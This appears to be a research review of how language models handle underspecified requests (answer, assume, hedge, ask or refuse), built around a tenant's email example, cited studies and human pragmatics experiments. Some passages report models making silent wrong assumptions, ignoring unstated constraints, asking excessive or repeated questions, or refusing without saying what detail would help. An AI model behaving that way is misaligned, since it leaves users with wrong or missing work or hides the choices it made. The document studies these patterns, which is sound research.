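# Varying how underspecified a request is, to measure when AI models answer, assume, hedge or ask

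## Underspecified requests and the ways a model can respond

An underspecified request leaves out or blurs information that the listener needs to work out what the speaker wants. Most everyday requests are underspecified to some degree, because people count on the listener to fill in the rest. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive such requests constantly. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) sampled 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used a language model to classify them. More than 23% were missing a detail, which made them hard to answer well. Yet most tests of language models use questions that state everything. A smaller group of studies starts with a complete request, removes information in steps, and records whether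 the model answers, guesses or asks.

Suppose that on Wednesday 3 June a tenant called Daniel wants a model to write to his landlord about a dripping tap. He could phrase the request at any of five specification levels.

| Level | Daniel's request | A plausible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write an email of under 80 words to my landlord, Ms Okafor, asking her to send a plumber to fix the dripping kitchen tap. I am home all day on Friday 12 June. Sign it Daniel. | The model writes the email. |
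| 2 | Write a short email to my landlord, Ms Okafor, asking her to send a plumber to fix the dripping kitchen tap. I am home all day on Friday 12 June. Sign it Daniel. | The model writes an email of about 50 words and makes no comment. |
| 3 | Write a short email to my landlord asking her to send a plumber to fix the kitchen tap. I am home next Friday. | The model writes the email and adds that it took "next Friday" to mean 12 June. |
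| 4 | Write a short email to my landlord about the kitchen tap. | The model offers two drafts: one requests a repair, the other asks permission to replace the tap. |
| 5 | Write to my landlord. | The model asks what Daniel wants to tell her. |

### What a request can leave open

"Next Friday" is ambiguous because it can reasonably mean 5 June or 12 June. "Short" is vague because a 40-word email is short and a 400-word email is not, but no exact length separates the two. At Level 4, the reason for writing is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) separates the same three things. "Bat" is ambiguous because it has two meanings, and "bald" is vague because some heads are borderline cases. When a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto plans to visit "one of my sisters", the phrase has one clear meaning but leaves out which sister.

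Researchers do not all keep to these distinctions. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, treat underspecification as the wider category. They count every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, since more information would select one reading, but they don't count every underspecified sentence as ambiguous. "Don't spend too much" is not ambiguous, though it omits what "Don't spend too much cash" supplies. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, call a query ambiguous whenever more than one valid solution fits it, so their definition also covers missing information. A survey by Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, found that two research teams had put the same question, about the real name of Gwen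 Stacy in a Spider-Man film, into quite different categories. Two studies of "ambiguity" may therefore have tested different things.

Underspecified requests differ in how much information they leave out, as well as in what kind. Dutta and colleagues measure the amount by counting the decisions a request leaves open. A query about the performance of senior employees leaves three: how to measure performance, whether seniority means age, rank or length of service, and what cutoff makes someone senior. Herlihy and colleagues built requests for films, gifts and plants in which the user had up to four requirements, and classed a request as critically underspecified if it revealed at most one of them.

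To find out which kinds of detail people omit, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of queries that three junior researchers had put to an AI research tool. In 176 cases the researcher's last version of a query contained information that the first version lacked. The additions concerned scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of cases, precise technical terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. (Some queries had lacked more than one.)

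*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information in a task into goal, context and constraints, each of which can be ambiguous or missing. The agents tested, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, completed 77.0% of runs with full information and 13.8% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they completed 77.5% but kept within the unstated constraints in only 4.7%. A missing goal and missing constraints each count as one gap but led to different failures, so the number of gaps is a poor guide to what will go wrong.

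Daniel's five levels vary the amount and the kind of underspecification at the same time. Level 3 makes the date vague, and Level 4 removes both the date and the purpose. If a model starts asking questions at Level 4, the cause could be the number of missing details or the loss of the purpose in particular.

A gap in a request doesn't need filling if the speaker is indifferent and will accept any reasonable choice, as Daniel probably will about the exact length of his email. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, put indifference at one end of a "ladder of specification" and overspecified requests at the other. In between, the speaker has preferences and expects the listener to work them out. That speaker may have a definite result in mind, may discover a preference only on seeing a draft, or may trust the listener's judgment. The wording seldom shows which. Such gaps are hard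 to avoid, partly because people often leave out what seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026). Daniel has listened to the tap drip all week, so "about the kitchen tap" may seem to him a complete instruction.

### How a model can respond

A model can read "next Friday" as 12 June and write the email without mentioning that the phrase could mean another date. This is a silent assumption, and the email doesn't show whether the model considered both dates or only one. If the model writes the same email but tells Daniel that it had to choose between two dates, it has made a stated assumption, which he can quickly correct.

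A model hedges when it covers several readings, as the two drafts at Level 4 do, or answers so generally that it chooses none, as in an email with a blank where the problem should go. The model can also ask a question, or stop without asking one, for instance by replying that it has too little information to write the email. Daniel then has no email and hasn't been told which detail would help.

Herlihy and colleagues sorted responses into seven types: refusal, direct response, hedging, clarification (up to three questions), interrogation (more than three), empty responses and a miscellaneous class. In one of their examples, a user asks whether an outfit suits tonight's event. A chatbot could say yes, give a verdict for each sort of event, or ask what the event is. These replies differ in how useful they are and how much the user has to read. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) adapted the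 scheme in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They limited "clarification" to a single brief question, defined refusal as declining without a follow-up question, and added a class for responses that discuss the problem without answering it.

Neither scheme separates stated assumptions from silent ones. Wen and colleagues separate them with the labels Unaware, Assume and Ask, but have no label for hedging. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the cases where an agent takes no action into asking, refusing and deferring. An agent defers when it stops after an analysis, a plan or a trial run without asking a question.

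A response can also both answer and ask. Many models, for example, write the draft and then ask whether to change the date. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses overlapping labels to record whether a response contains an answer, a question or a refusal, and separately counts responses that contain only an answer. If each response can have only one label, a draft followed by a question must be counted as either an answer or a question. That choice alone can change a model's clarification rate, which is the share of runs in which it asks the user for relevant information.

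### Response curves

The independent variable, the one thing an experimenter deliberately changes, is the specification level here. Keeping everything else the same requires matched variants, which are versions of one task that differ only in how much the request specifies. Ji and colleagues, for example, gave agents the same files, tools and scoring rules and changed only the instruction. A clear question about chemistry and an ambiguous one about football are not matched, because they also differ in subject and difficulty.

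Removing detail usually means rewording the request, and the new wording could cause errors. Laban and colleagues split a word problem about snowballs into five short pieces, the first of which asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. To check whether the rewording caused errors, they gave models all five pieces at once as well as one at a time. If a model solves the problem when it gets the pieces together but fails when they arrive one at a time, the rewording did not cause the failure.

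All variants share one intended task, which is what the complete request asks for. Wen and colleagues score the answers to the reduced and complete queries against the complete query, and take the average difference as the effect of the missing detail. This measures how well the model recovered what the user wanted, not whether its response was sensible given the words. At Level 4, a polite request for permission to replace the tap is a fair reading of Daniel's words but fails his intended task. A good question also fails it until Daniel answers. A graded test therefore needs to record the kind of response as well as a score.

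A response curve plots that record. At each level, the experimenter divides the number of runs that gave a certain kind of response by the number of all runs at that level. Each kind of response gets its own line, and if every response has exactly one label, the lines add up to 100% at every level. Here are the asking lines of two invented models:

| Share of runs in which the model asks | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
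|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 2% | 4% | 96% | 98% |
| Model B | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

Model A switches sharply. Its curve would suggest that losing one particular detail triggers the question, most likely the email's purpose, though a cruder cue such as the request's length could produce the same jump. Model B shifts gradually, as a model might if each missing detail lowered its confidence about what the user wants and so made it more likely to ask. But the average over a hundred tasks would also be a smooth slope if the model switched sharply on every task, at a different level each time. Telling these explanations apart requires separate curves for each task, with many runs at every level.

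In tests by Herlihy and colleagues, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, mostly answered directly whether the request was complete, slightly underspecified or critically underspecified. It hedged and asked questions only somewhat more often as detail was removed. When the researchers instructed it to ask about important factors that the user had not mentioned, and otherwise to answer, it asked many questions when the request was critically underspecified, fewer when the gaps were minor, and mostly answered when there were none. A response curve therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model. Models also don't always ask more as requests get vaguer. Ji and colleagues found that asking peaked at the third of four levels of vagueness about the intended action and fell at the vaguest.

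### What an average hides

Model A and Model B both ask in 50% of runs, averaged over the four underspecified levels. That average hides a difference on "next Friday", which Model A almost never asks about and Model B asks about in 40% of runs.

*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tests models with questions about photographs at four levels of ambiguity. Each level has a fitting response: answer a clear question, infer an obvious referent from the picture, list the answers when there are two or three candidates, and ask for clarification when there are many. After the researchers explained these options to the models, GPT-5 chose the fitting response in 42.25% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, in 42.22%. GPT-5 did much better on obvious referents, with 59.0% against Qwen's 5.89%, but when the fitting response was to ask, Qwen scored 46.11% and GPT-5 only 4.78%. The overall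 scores therefore don't show which model is better suited to a task where wrong guesses cause serious problems.

The appropriate response to more ambiguous requests is open to dispute. When Jang and Kim compared their assignments with the majority choice of three people, they matched on 98 of 100 questions at the two clearest levels and on 64 of 100 at the other two.

A clarification rate measured only on underspecified requests is also flawed because a model can reach 100% by asking every time. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask, therefore also reports how accurately the agent judges when to ask, across both complete and underspecified instructions. Methods with similar clarification rates differed substantially in this accuracy. The rate alone doesn't separate a model's sensitivity (how well it tells the two kinds of request apart) from its criterion (how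 much evidence it needs before it asks).

Always asking and never asking are both bad policies because they ignore how much the missing detail matters. If the model picks the wrong Friday, the plumber finds nobody home, when Daniel could have answered a question in a few seconds. If it writes 50 words where he imagined 70, no harm is done. Decision theorists would compare the time and effort a question takes with the expected regret of acting now, meaning the average loss compared with acting on full information.

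Dutta and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off with a simulated user, a language model that answers the tested model's questions. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation when it had no guidance about ambiguity. An instruction to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut this to 0.28, but the average conversation grew from 1.90 turns to 4.20, and repeated questions rose from 0.12 per conversation to 1.83. The share of clean conversations, those with no wrong assumption and no repeated or irrelevant question, fell from 31.84% to 24.61%. On requests for charts, the same instruction raised that share from 19.90% to 29.63%. A more selective prompt, which the researchers refined by reviewing the model's mistakes, did better than both no guidance and the instruction to always ask, with 39.49% clean conversations on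 AmbigQA and 32.03% on the chart requests. Every request in these tests was ambiguous, and a model that always asks would have scored worse if some had been complete.

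## When people ask: theory and experiments

If Daniel asked his sister to "write to my landlord about the kitchen tap", she would probably manage. She has heard the tap drip, knows what tenants usually write to landlords about, and can ring him if she gets stuck. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied why speakers can leave so much to their listeners. More recent experiments on how listeners choose between guessing and asking suggest what a response curve for people might look like.

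### Why speakers leave things out

The philosopher Paul Grice's cooperative principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* quotes it, begins "Make your conversational contribution such as is required", meaning required by the purpose of the conversation at that point. Two of its maxims concern quantity, and they say that speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A short request can satisfy both maxims. Daniel's sister already knows that the tap drips, so telling her again would add nothing.

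Listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating. In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other person replies only that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. The reply doesn't mention milk, but a listener who assumes it is relevant works out that the milk has run out and that more is coming.

Grice's maxims also apply to the person responding. One maxim is to be truthful and have evidence for what you say, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can conflict with being informative. An email saying that Daniel is home on 12 June gives Ms Okafor the detail she needs, but it may be false if the writer guessed the date. The writer could ask Daniel for the date instead of guessing.

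How much a speaker can omit depends on common ground, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* defines as the information that people in a conversation presume they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in *Common ground* (1996), argues that each piece of common ground needs a shared basis, meaning something that both people are aware of, that shows each of them the other is aware of it too, and that indicates the information. For example, a father and son might each think they agree that the father will be home at six, because each left a note saying so, though neither has read the other's. Their beliefs match, but neither has good grounds for thinking that the other shares his.

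Clark separates communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same group (such as English speakers or classical music enthusiasts), from personal common ground, which comes from shared experience. Daniel and his sister share both kinds. A language model in a new chat has at most the communal kind. It can draw on what tenants usually write to landlords, but it has no experience of this tap. People also misjudge what they share. In one of Clark's examples, a father mentions "the snail shell" that he and his son looked at on the beach, and learns only from his son's puzzled reply that the son took it for a conch.

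These omissions make language more efficient. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue mathematically that every efficient communication system will be ambiguous if context carries information about meaning. Removing every ambiguity would take words that partly repeat what the context supplies.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, also count the effort of repairs. Grounding is their term for the process by which people establish that they have understood each other to a degree "sufficient for current purposes". People try to limit the total work both of them do before they accept that the message has been understood. Speakers under time pressure may therefore start with a rough version and fix it later. Sometimes a rough version is the best they can do, because they don't know what the listener knows. One speaker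 described an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone, to check whether that was enough. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, similarly found in a communication task that speakers prefer to offer a simple phrase, which the partner either accepts by letting the conversation continue or helps to repair.

On this account, a short request followed by a question can take the two people the least combined effort. Acting on the request can also replace a question, because what the listener does next shows how they understood it. If the draft mentions 12 June, Daniel can see which Friday the writer chose.

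There is evidence against the cooperative part of this account. Davies (2006) derived predictions about dialogue from several principles of effort and tested them by coding how much effort speakers put into their utterances. The results favoured the principle that each person saves their own effort over the principle that partners minimise their joint effort. If that holds generally, a request may be short because the speaker didn't bother to add more, so its shortness is weak evidence that the speaker thought it was clear.

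### How listeners choose a meaning

The rational speech act model turns Grice's idea into a calculation. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a listener who works backwards from what a helpful speaker would have said. With m for a possible meaning and u for the utterance, the listener formula is:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the prior, or how likely the meaning was before the speaker said anything. P(u | m) is the probability that a speaker with that meaning would choose those words. The listener multiplies the two for each meaning, then divides each product by the sum of the products so the results add up to 1.

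To calculate P(u | m), the model assumes a speaker who chooses among several phrases. The speaker favours phrases that take less effort and that would lead a literal-minded listener to the right meaning.

Suppose Daniel's sister thinks it 90% likely that he wants a repair, and 10% likely that he wants permission to replace the tap. He says "about the kitchen tap". He could have named either purpose outright, but that takes more words, and to account for the extra effort the speaker's score for a longer phrase is halved in this example. The calculation then goes as follows:

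1. The short phrase fits both purposes, so a literal-minded listener would stay at 90% for a repair and 10% for a replacement.
2. If Daniel wants a repair, the short phrase scores 0.9 and the longer one 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. He uses the short phrase with probability 0.9 / 1.4, or 64%.
3. If he wants a replacement, the short phrase scores only 0.1 and the longer one 0.5. He uses the short phrase with probability 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%.
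4. His sister multiplies each by the prior: 0.64 × 0.9 = 0.58 for a repair and 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.017 for a replacement. The probability of a repair is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.017), or about 97%.

The phrase is clear mainly because one purpose was far more likely from the start, and also because someone with the unusual purpose would probably have spelled it out. If the two purposes had been equally likely, the same calculation would have left her at 50% for each.

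People seem to reserve short forms for likely meanings. *Brief at the risk of being misunderstood* discusses an experiment by Kanwal and colleagues (2017) in which speakers had to be accurate and brief. Over time, they tended to use the short form for the more frequent meaning.

The choice of words can also conflict with the prior. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses a game in which "blue" fits both a blue square and a blue circle. A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so "blue" hints at the square. If the listener had reason to expect the circle, the formula weighs that expectation against the hint.

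A listener can therefore learn from what a speaker leaves out. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, uses the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies", where there were four cookies and Alex was equally likely beforehand to have eaten any number from none to four. Read literally, "some" leaves a 25% chance that Alex ate all four. But in this example a speaker who knew that Alex ate all four would say "all" 80% of the time, and applying the listener formula lowers the chance to about 6%. By the same reasoning, Daniel's silence about the email's length suggests that he doesn't care much about it. His silence about the date might mean the same, or he might have forgotten to mention it.

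The model has good support in simple games. In one set of experiments that Goodman and Frank describe, participants divided 100 dollars among geometric shapes according to which one they thought a speaker meant. Their average bets closely matched the model's predictions once the researchers had measured the priors separately. But Goodman and Frank acknowledge evidence that real speakers are egocentric and prone to errors, and that they often say more than the game requires.

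A listener with the wrong prior can also follow the formula perfectly and still choose the wrong meaning. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PLEASQLARIFY*, apply this to software that turns ordinary language into database queries. A user who asks "What products do we sell?" wants a list of products and considers the question clear. It is ambiguous to the software, which may favour showing every column in the table, and the user has no way of knowing that. Human experts also receive unclear requests. Chan and colleagues cite a collection of 2,459 conversations in which people asked database experts for queries, and 31.9% of them contained an instruction that needed clarification.

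### Expected regret and the decision to ask

The listener formula gives a probability for each meaning, but doesn't determine what to do. A 97% chance of being right is enough for a draft email, which Daniel can correct, but might be too little for knocking down a wall. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models this decision.

In their main example, a customer walks into a bar and asks "What drinks do you have?" The customer wants either a soft drink or a cocktail. Let ε be the probability of the less likely goal, here the cocktail, so ε is at most 0.5. The bartender can list only the soft drinks, only the cocktails, or everything. A short list has a payoff of 1 if it matches the customer's goal and 0 if it doesn't. A full list always serves the customer but takes longer, so its payoff is 1 minus a penalty, δ.

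| Answer | Payoff if the customer wants a soft drink | Payoff if the customer wants a cocktail | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks only | 1 | 0 | 1 − ε |
| Cocktails only | 0 | 1 | ε |
| Everything | 1 − δ | 1 − δ | 1 − δ |

A bartender who knew the goal could always get a payoff of 1, so the regret of an answer is 1 minus its payoff. Listing only soft drinks has an expected regret of ε, because the answer is useless when the customer wants a cocktail. Listing everything has a regret of δ whichever goal the customer has. The expected regret of acting now is that of the better answer, which is the smaller of ε and δ.

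The probability of asking rises with that regret:

P(ask) = Logistic(τ × (regret − c))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant c is the regret at which the bartender asks half the time, and τ controls how steeply asking increases around that point. If the bartender doesn't ask, the model assigns higher probabilities to those of the three answers with higher expected payoffs, and α controls how strongly payoffs affect these probabilities.

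The table below works this out for δ = 0.3, τ = 5, c = 0.2 and α = 5.

| ε | Expected regret | Asks | Lists the likelier kind | Lists everything | Lists the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 32% | 52% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 62% | 8% | 22% | 8% |

Asking rises from 32% to 50%, then to 62% when ε is 0.3. It stays there because, from that point, the bartender loses least by listing everything, and that loss doesn't depend on what the customer wants. A response curve can therefore flatten even when the listener notices the extra uncertainty, if the listener has a safe way to hedge.

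Daniel's request at Level 4 has the same structure. Two short drafts correspond to the full list, and he can read both quickly. Answering at once can therefore cause only a little regret, so the model predicts fewer questions than it would for a long report, which people would not want to read twice.

### Two experiments on asking

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the idea with 125 English speakers recruited online. Each read four short scenes like the one in the bar and picked one of four replies: a clarification question, a full list of options, a list of only the first kind, or a list of only the second. The customer was either equally likely to prefer each kind or almost certain to prefer one of them. Each scene had either two or four options of each kind, so a full list had four or eight items.

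The results fit the theory reasonably well. With eight items to list, participants asked more often when the preference was uncertain, by 1.58 on the log-odds scale (95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). Under the statistical model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. With only four items, there was no clear difference in asking (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58), and participants who were uncertain of the preference more often listed everything instead (2.00, interval 0.87 to 3.74). The interval for the difference in asking is wide, so uncertainty could still have a modest effect on asking when the list is short.

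In this experiment, the partial lists began with a condition like "if you want a soft drink, we have these", so a participant who chose a partial list was stating an assumption. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often people would make an assumption without saying so.

The researchers fitted their model to these choices. They estimated δ at 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one, ε at 0.49 for an uncertain preference and 0.17 for a nearly certain one, τ at 3.6 and c at 0.18. With these values, the formula gives asking rates for the long list of roughly 62% when the preference is uncertain and 49% when it is nearly certain, and roughly 44% for the short list in both cases. These predictions were consistent with the data. The model predicted the other replies less well, partly because participants with no information about the customer's preference tended to pick the kind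 of drink mentioned last in the scene.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared their model with versions that left out either the cost or the uncertainty, and with one that averaged regret over all the answers. Theirs fitted best. The first two rivals are weak because expected regret is the smaller of ε and δ, so setting either to zero makes regret zero in every condition and the predicted rate of asking constant. A version in which asking rose with uncertainty alone would have been a harder test. The fitted curve also makes the odd prediction that a bartender who knew exactly what the customer wanted, and so had zero regret, would still ask about 34% of the time. The experiment had no condition without uncertainty, so it could not test this.

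The second experiment did include one. It used instructions instead of questions. The researchers recruited 120 participants and excluded two for failing attention checks. In one scene, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to show how likely they were to open each cabinet, ask which one held the pots, or respond in some other way. Other scenes left unclear how to do something or by when. The researchers also varied how bad a mistake would be, from harmlessly opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

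| Change in average rating (points out of 100) | Asking for clarification | Acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to low uncertainty | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From low to high uncertainty | 0.0 | −7.9 |
| From cheap to costly mistakes | +4.5 | −6.6 |

Asking jumped as soon as there was any uncertainty and then stayed flat as uncertainty grew, while direct action kept falling. Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret this to mean that people first judge whether they know enough to act, with something close to a threshold, and then separately compare the available actions in finer steps. The researchers did not fit their model to these ratings.

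Three levels are too few to establish a threshold. With two equally likely cabinets, the chance of opening the wrong one is already 50%, and with three it is 67%. The experiment has no condition with a 5% or 20% chance of error, where a gradual increase would be easiest to see. A smooth curve can look like a jump when it is measured at such widely spaced points. For example, if opening the wrong cabinet carries a penalty of 1 and hedging is impossible, the logistic formula with τ = 5 and c = 0.2 gives asking rates of 27%, 82% and 91% for one, two and three cabinets.

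The decline in direct action may also come from pooling the ratings participants gave to each cabinet. Someone equally willing to act in every scene might give 60 to a single cabinet, 30 to each of two, or 20 to each of three. The average would fall without that person becoming more hesitant. The sliders made this more likely because they started at equal proportions and controlled a pie chart that showed how each option compared with the rest.

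The pattern also varied with the kind of information missing. Most of the jump in asking came from scenes about which object the speaker meant. The effects for how and when to do something went in the same direction but narrowly missed the researchers' standard for a credible effect. The gradual decline in direct action, however, came from the how and when scenes.

This experiment supports the central prediction, that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious, less strongly than the bar scenes do. Going from no uncertainty to low uncertainty raised the rating for asking by 21.2 points when mistakes were serious and by 18.6 when they were minor, and the intervals overlap heavily. Participants took both uncertainty and the seriousness of mistakes into account, but there is little sign that one strengthened the effect of the other on asking.

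Ratings also measure what people think they would do. Moving a slider towards a question takes no more effort than moving it towards an action, and nobody has to wait for the reply or risk looking foolish in front of a boss. Participants didn't have to notice the gap either, because the list of possible replies already contained the question "Which cabinet are the pots in?" The ratings are therefore better evidence of how people weigh a gap they know about than of how often they would ask about one in conversation.

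### What people do in recorded conversations

In the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, pairs of people build structures from coloured blocks. The architect can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks, so they type instructions to the builder, who places the blocks. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) combines two sets of expert annotations for 100 of these conversations to compare ambiguous references with the questions people asked.

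Builders almost never asked about ambiguous references. In the annotations, 16 phrases could refer to two or more things in the block world, such as "the red end" when either end of a red row would fit. No builder asked about any of them. Another 24 phrases, mostly "this" or "that", could refer to more than one thing in the conversation itself. Madge and colleagues found a related question near only one of them.

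Many of these ambiguities didn't matter. When an architect says "that's perfect", it makes no difference whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. Others led builders to redo work. One architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed, the architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder redid the work before asking "like that?" Another builder had to revise extensively after misunderstanding "the same thing on the other side".

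The same people asked many other questions. The 100 conversations contain 182 clarification questions and 218 that seek confirmation, and 77% include at least one clarification question. Builders asked about missing details of the task, such as the color of the blocks ("what color blocks?") or how to orient two orange blocks. They also acted first and checked afterwards, with questions like "is this right?"

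Madge and colleagues gave language models the same conversations up to the point of ambiguity. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, asked a relevant question for 5 of the 16 ambiguous phrases in the block world. The comparison favours asking, because the instructions told models playing the builder that they must include a question if anything was potentially unclear. The study didn't measure whether the questions would have helped, but it does show that people often leave an ambiguity alone even when someone looking for it can find it.

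CoDraw, a drawing game, gives a picture closer to a graded test. A "teller" describes a scene in writing, and a "drawer" recreates it from 58 pieces of clip art, each of which can be small, medium or large. About 40% of the conversations contain a clarification question. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, used keywords to group tellers' opening instructions by what they left out. Keeping to instructions that mention exactly one piece of clip art gives this comparison:

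| Opening instruction | Number of instructions | Followed by a clarification question | Followed by a question about the missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives size and location | 3,805 | 7.6% | – |
| Leaves out size | 1,388 | 19.5% | about 8% |
| Leaves out location | 76 | 46.1% | about 26% |

People asked more when a detail was missing, and more about location than about size. That is roughly what expected regret would predict. There are only three sizes, so a guess is often right, whereas the drawer could put a tree almost anywhere. But even when the location was missing, most drawers didn't ask about it. Some people are more cautious than others, as Testoni and Fernández point out, and some may expect the teller to supply the detail later. The instructions also aren't matched variants, because different tellers wrote them about different scenes. Tellers who omitted the location may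 have been unclear in other ways.

### Why people ask less in conversation

Asking looks like the normal response to uncertainty in the experiments of Tsvilodub and colleagues, but like the exception in the recorded games. Part of the difference comes from how easily a mistake can be corrected. A builder can remove a misplaced block in seconds, and the architect is watching, so acting on a guess gets the information almost as quickly as asking would. If the guess was right, the work is already done. In the regret model's terms, the loss from acting now is small, unlike in the sledgehammer scene, where a mistake can't be corrected this way.

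People in these games also have to notice for themselves that an instruction is unclear. Annotators who examined each phrase for possible meanings found ambiguities that a builder busy with the task may never have considered. When a builder doesn't ask, the transcript can't show whether the builder missed the second meaning, thought it unlikely, or noticed it and took a chance. Testoni and Fernández treat questions as a sign of human uncertainty because the game didn't record other clues, such as hesitation or eye movements.

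Typing a question also takes effort, and Davies's finding that speakers save their own effort fits this explanation. A builder who guesses avoids writing a message, and the architect has to write the correction if the guess is wrong.

The kind of gap can't fully explain when people ask. Madge and colleagues found that people hardly ever asked about references, but in the second experiment of Tsvilodub and colleagues, scenes about references produced the clearest jump in asking. The whole task in the kitchen depended on finding the right cabinet, while many unclear references in the block world had no effect on what the builder should do next. Whether an ambiguity changes the right action seems to predict human questions better than whether a phrase is ambiguous.

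### Whether models should copy people

Human behaviour is a sensible standard for working out what a request means. Daniel writes as people write to one another, relying on his reader to fill in the gaps as a person would. A model that takes "about the kitchen tap" to mean a repair is right if that is what people in his position usually mean.

A good time for a person to ask a question may be a poor one for a model. Testoni and Fernández tested this with a small neural network that plays the drawer in CoDraw. Without asking questions, it chose the right size for 76.9% of the clip art. When it asked about size at the points where human drawers had asked, accuracy rose only to 77.3%, and the overall quality of the drawings didn't improve. When it asked whenever its own uncertainty about size passed a low threshold, accuracy reached 87.3%.

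That comparison isn't quite fair, since the network asked far more questions with the low threshold than human drawers did. But with the highest threshold on its own uncertainty, it asked only about one question per conversation and still reached 82.4%. A version that instead followed a separate model trained to imitate human decisions about when to ask reached 80.1%, with up to 1.5 questions per conversation.

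The network's uncertainty was also a poor predictor of when people asked. Testoni and Fernández used it to predict human questions and scored the predictions by average precision, which would be 1 if every real question ranked above every other turn. The score was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for random guesses. The model trained directly on human decisions scored only 0.35. People differ so much in when they ask that there may not be a consistent rule to learn. All these results come from a network with 3.3 million parameters. Current language models are far larger, and their uncertainty may be closer to a person's.

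Human drawers did much better than the network despite their silence. Their drawings scored 4.42 on a scale from 0 to 5, against at most 3.40 for the versions of the network that asked only about size. People who don't ask may have understood the instruction from general knowledge that the network lacked, and a network without that knowledge should not copy their silence.

Wrong assumptions and hedging also have different consequences for people and models. A builder who assumes wrongly gets corrected within a turn or two. A model that works alone for an hour on a wrong assumption can waste the whole hour, and one that sends an email can't take it back. But a model can hedge quickly, producing two drafts in the time a person needs for one sentence, though Daniel still has to read both.

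Weighing expected regret against the burden of a question would take these differences into account, but both are hard to quantify. Tsvilodub and colleagues concede that there is no obvious common unit for the time lost to a long answer and the damage from breaking down the wrong door, and they didn't vary the burden of asking. Anyone who scores a model this way has to decide how many seconds of Daniel's attention count as much as a missed visit from the plumber.

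## Comparisons of ambiguous questions with clear ones

The simplest experiments on underspecified requests compare a model's responses to clear questions with its responses to ambiguous ones. For Daniel, this would mean testing only the complete request at Level 1 and one vaguer version. Most of these studies use short factual questions, which are easy to score and available in the thousands.

### Two collections of ambiguous questions

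For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. If a question had several answers, the workers wrote a more specific version of it for each answer. For a question about when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, they wrote one version about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (4 November 2001) and another about the release in cinemas (16 November). More than half of the questions reserved for evaluating models had at least two answers.

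This kind of ambiguity is hard to see without looking up the film. When Min and colleagues trained a program to spot ambiguous questions from the wording alone, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. People struggled too, and when two workers listed the answers to the same question, the average agreement between their lists was only 60.8 out of 100. For the evaluation questions, another worker therefore checked and combined the lists.

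*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity that is visible in the wording from ambiguity that takes background knowledge to notice. "Who won?" is plainly incomplete, but a model that doesn't know about a film's London premiere has no reason to ask which release date the user means. A low clarification rate on AmbigQA can therefore result from missing knowledge as well as poor judgment about when to ask.

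Min and colleagues wanted models to hedge by listing every answer along with the version of the question it fits, which would spare the user a longer conversation. Their best model found only about a quarter of the answers to questions that had several. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) later presented 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a suitable clarification question to ask the user.

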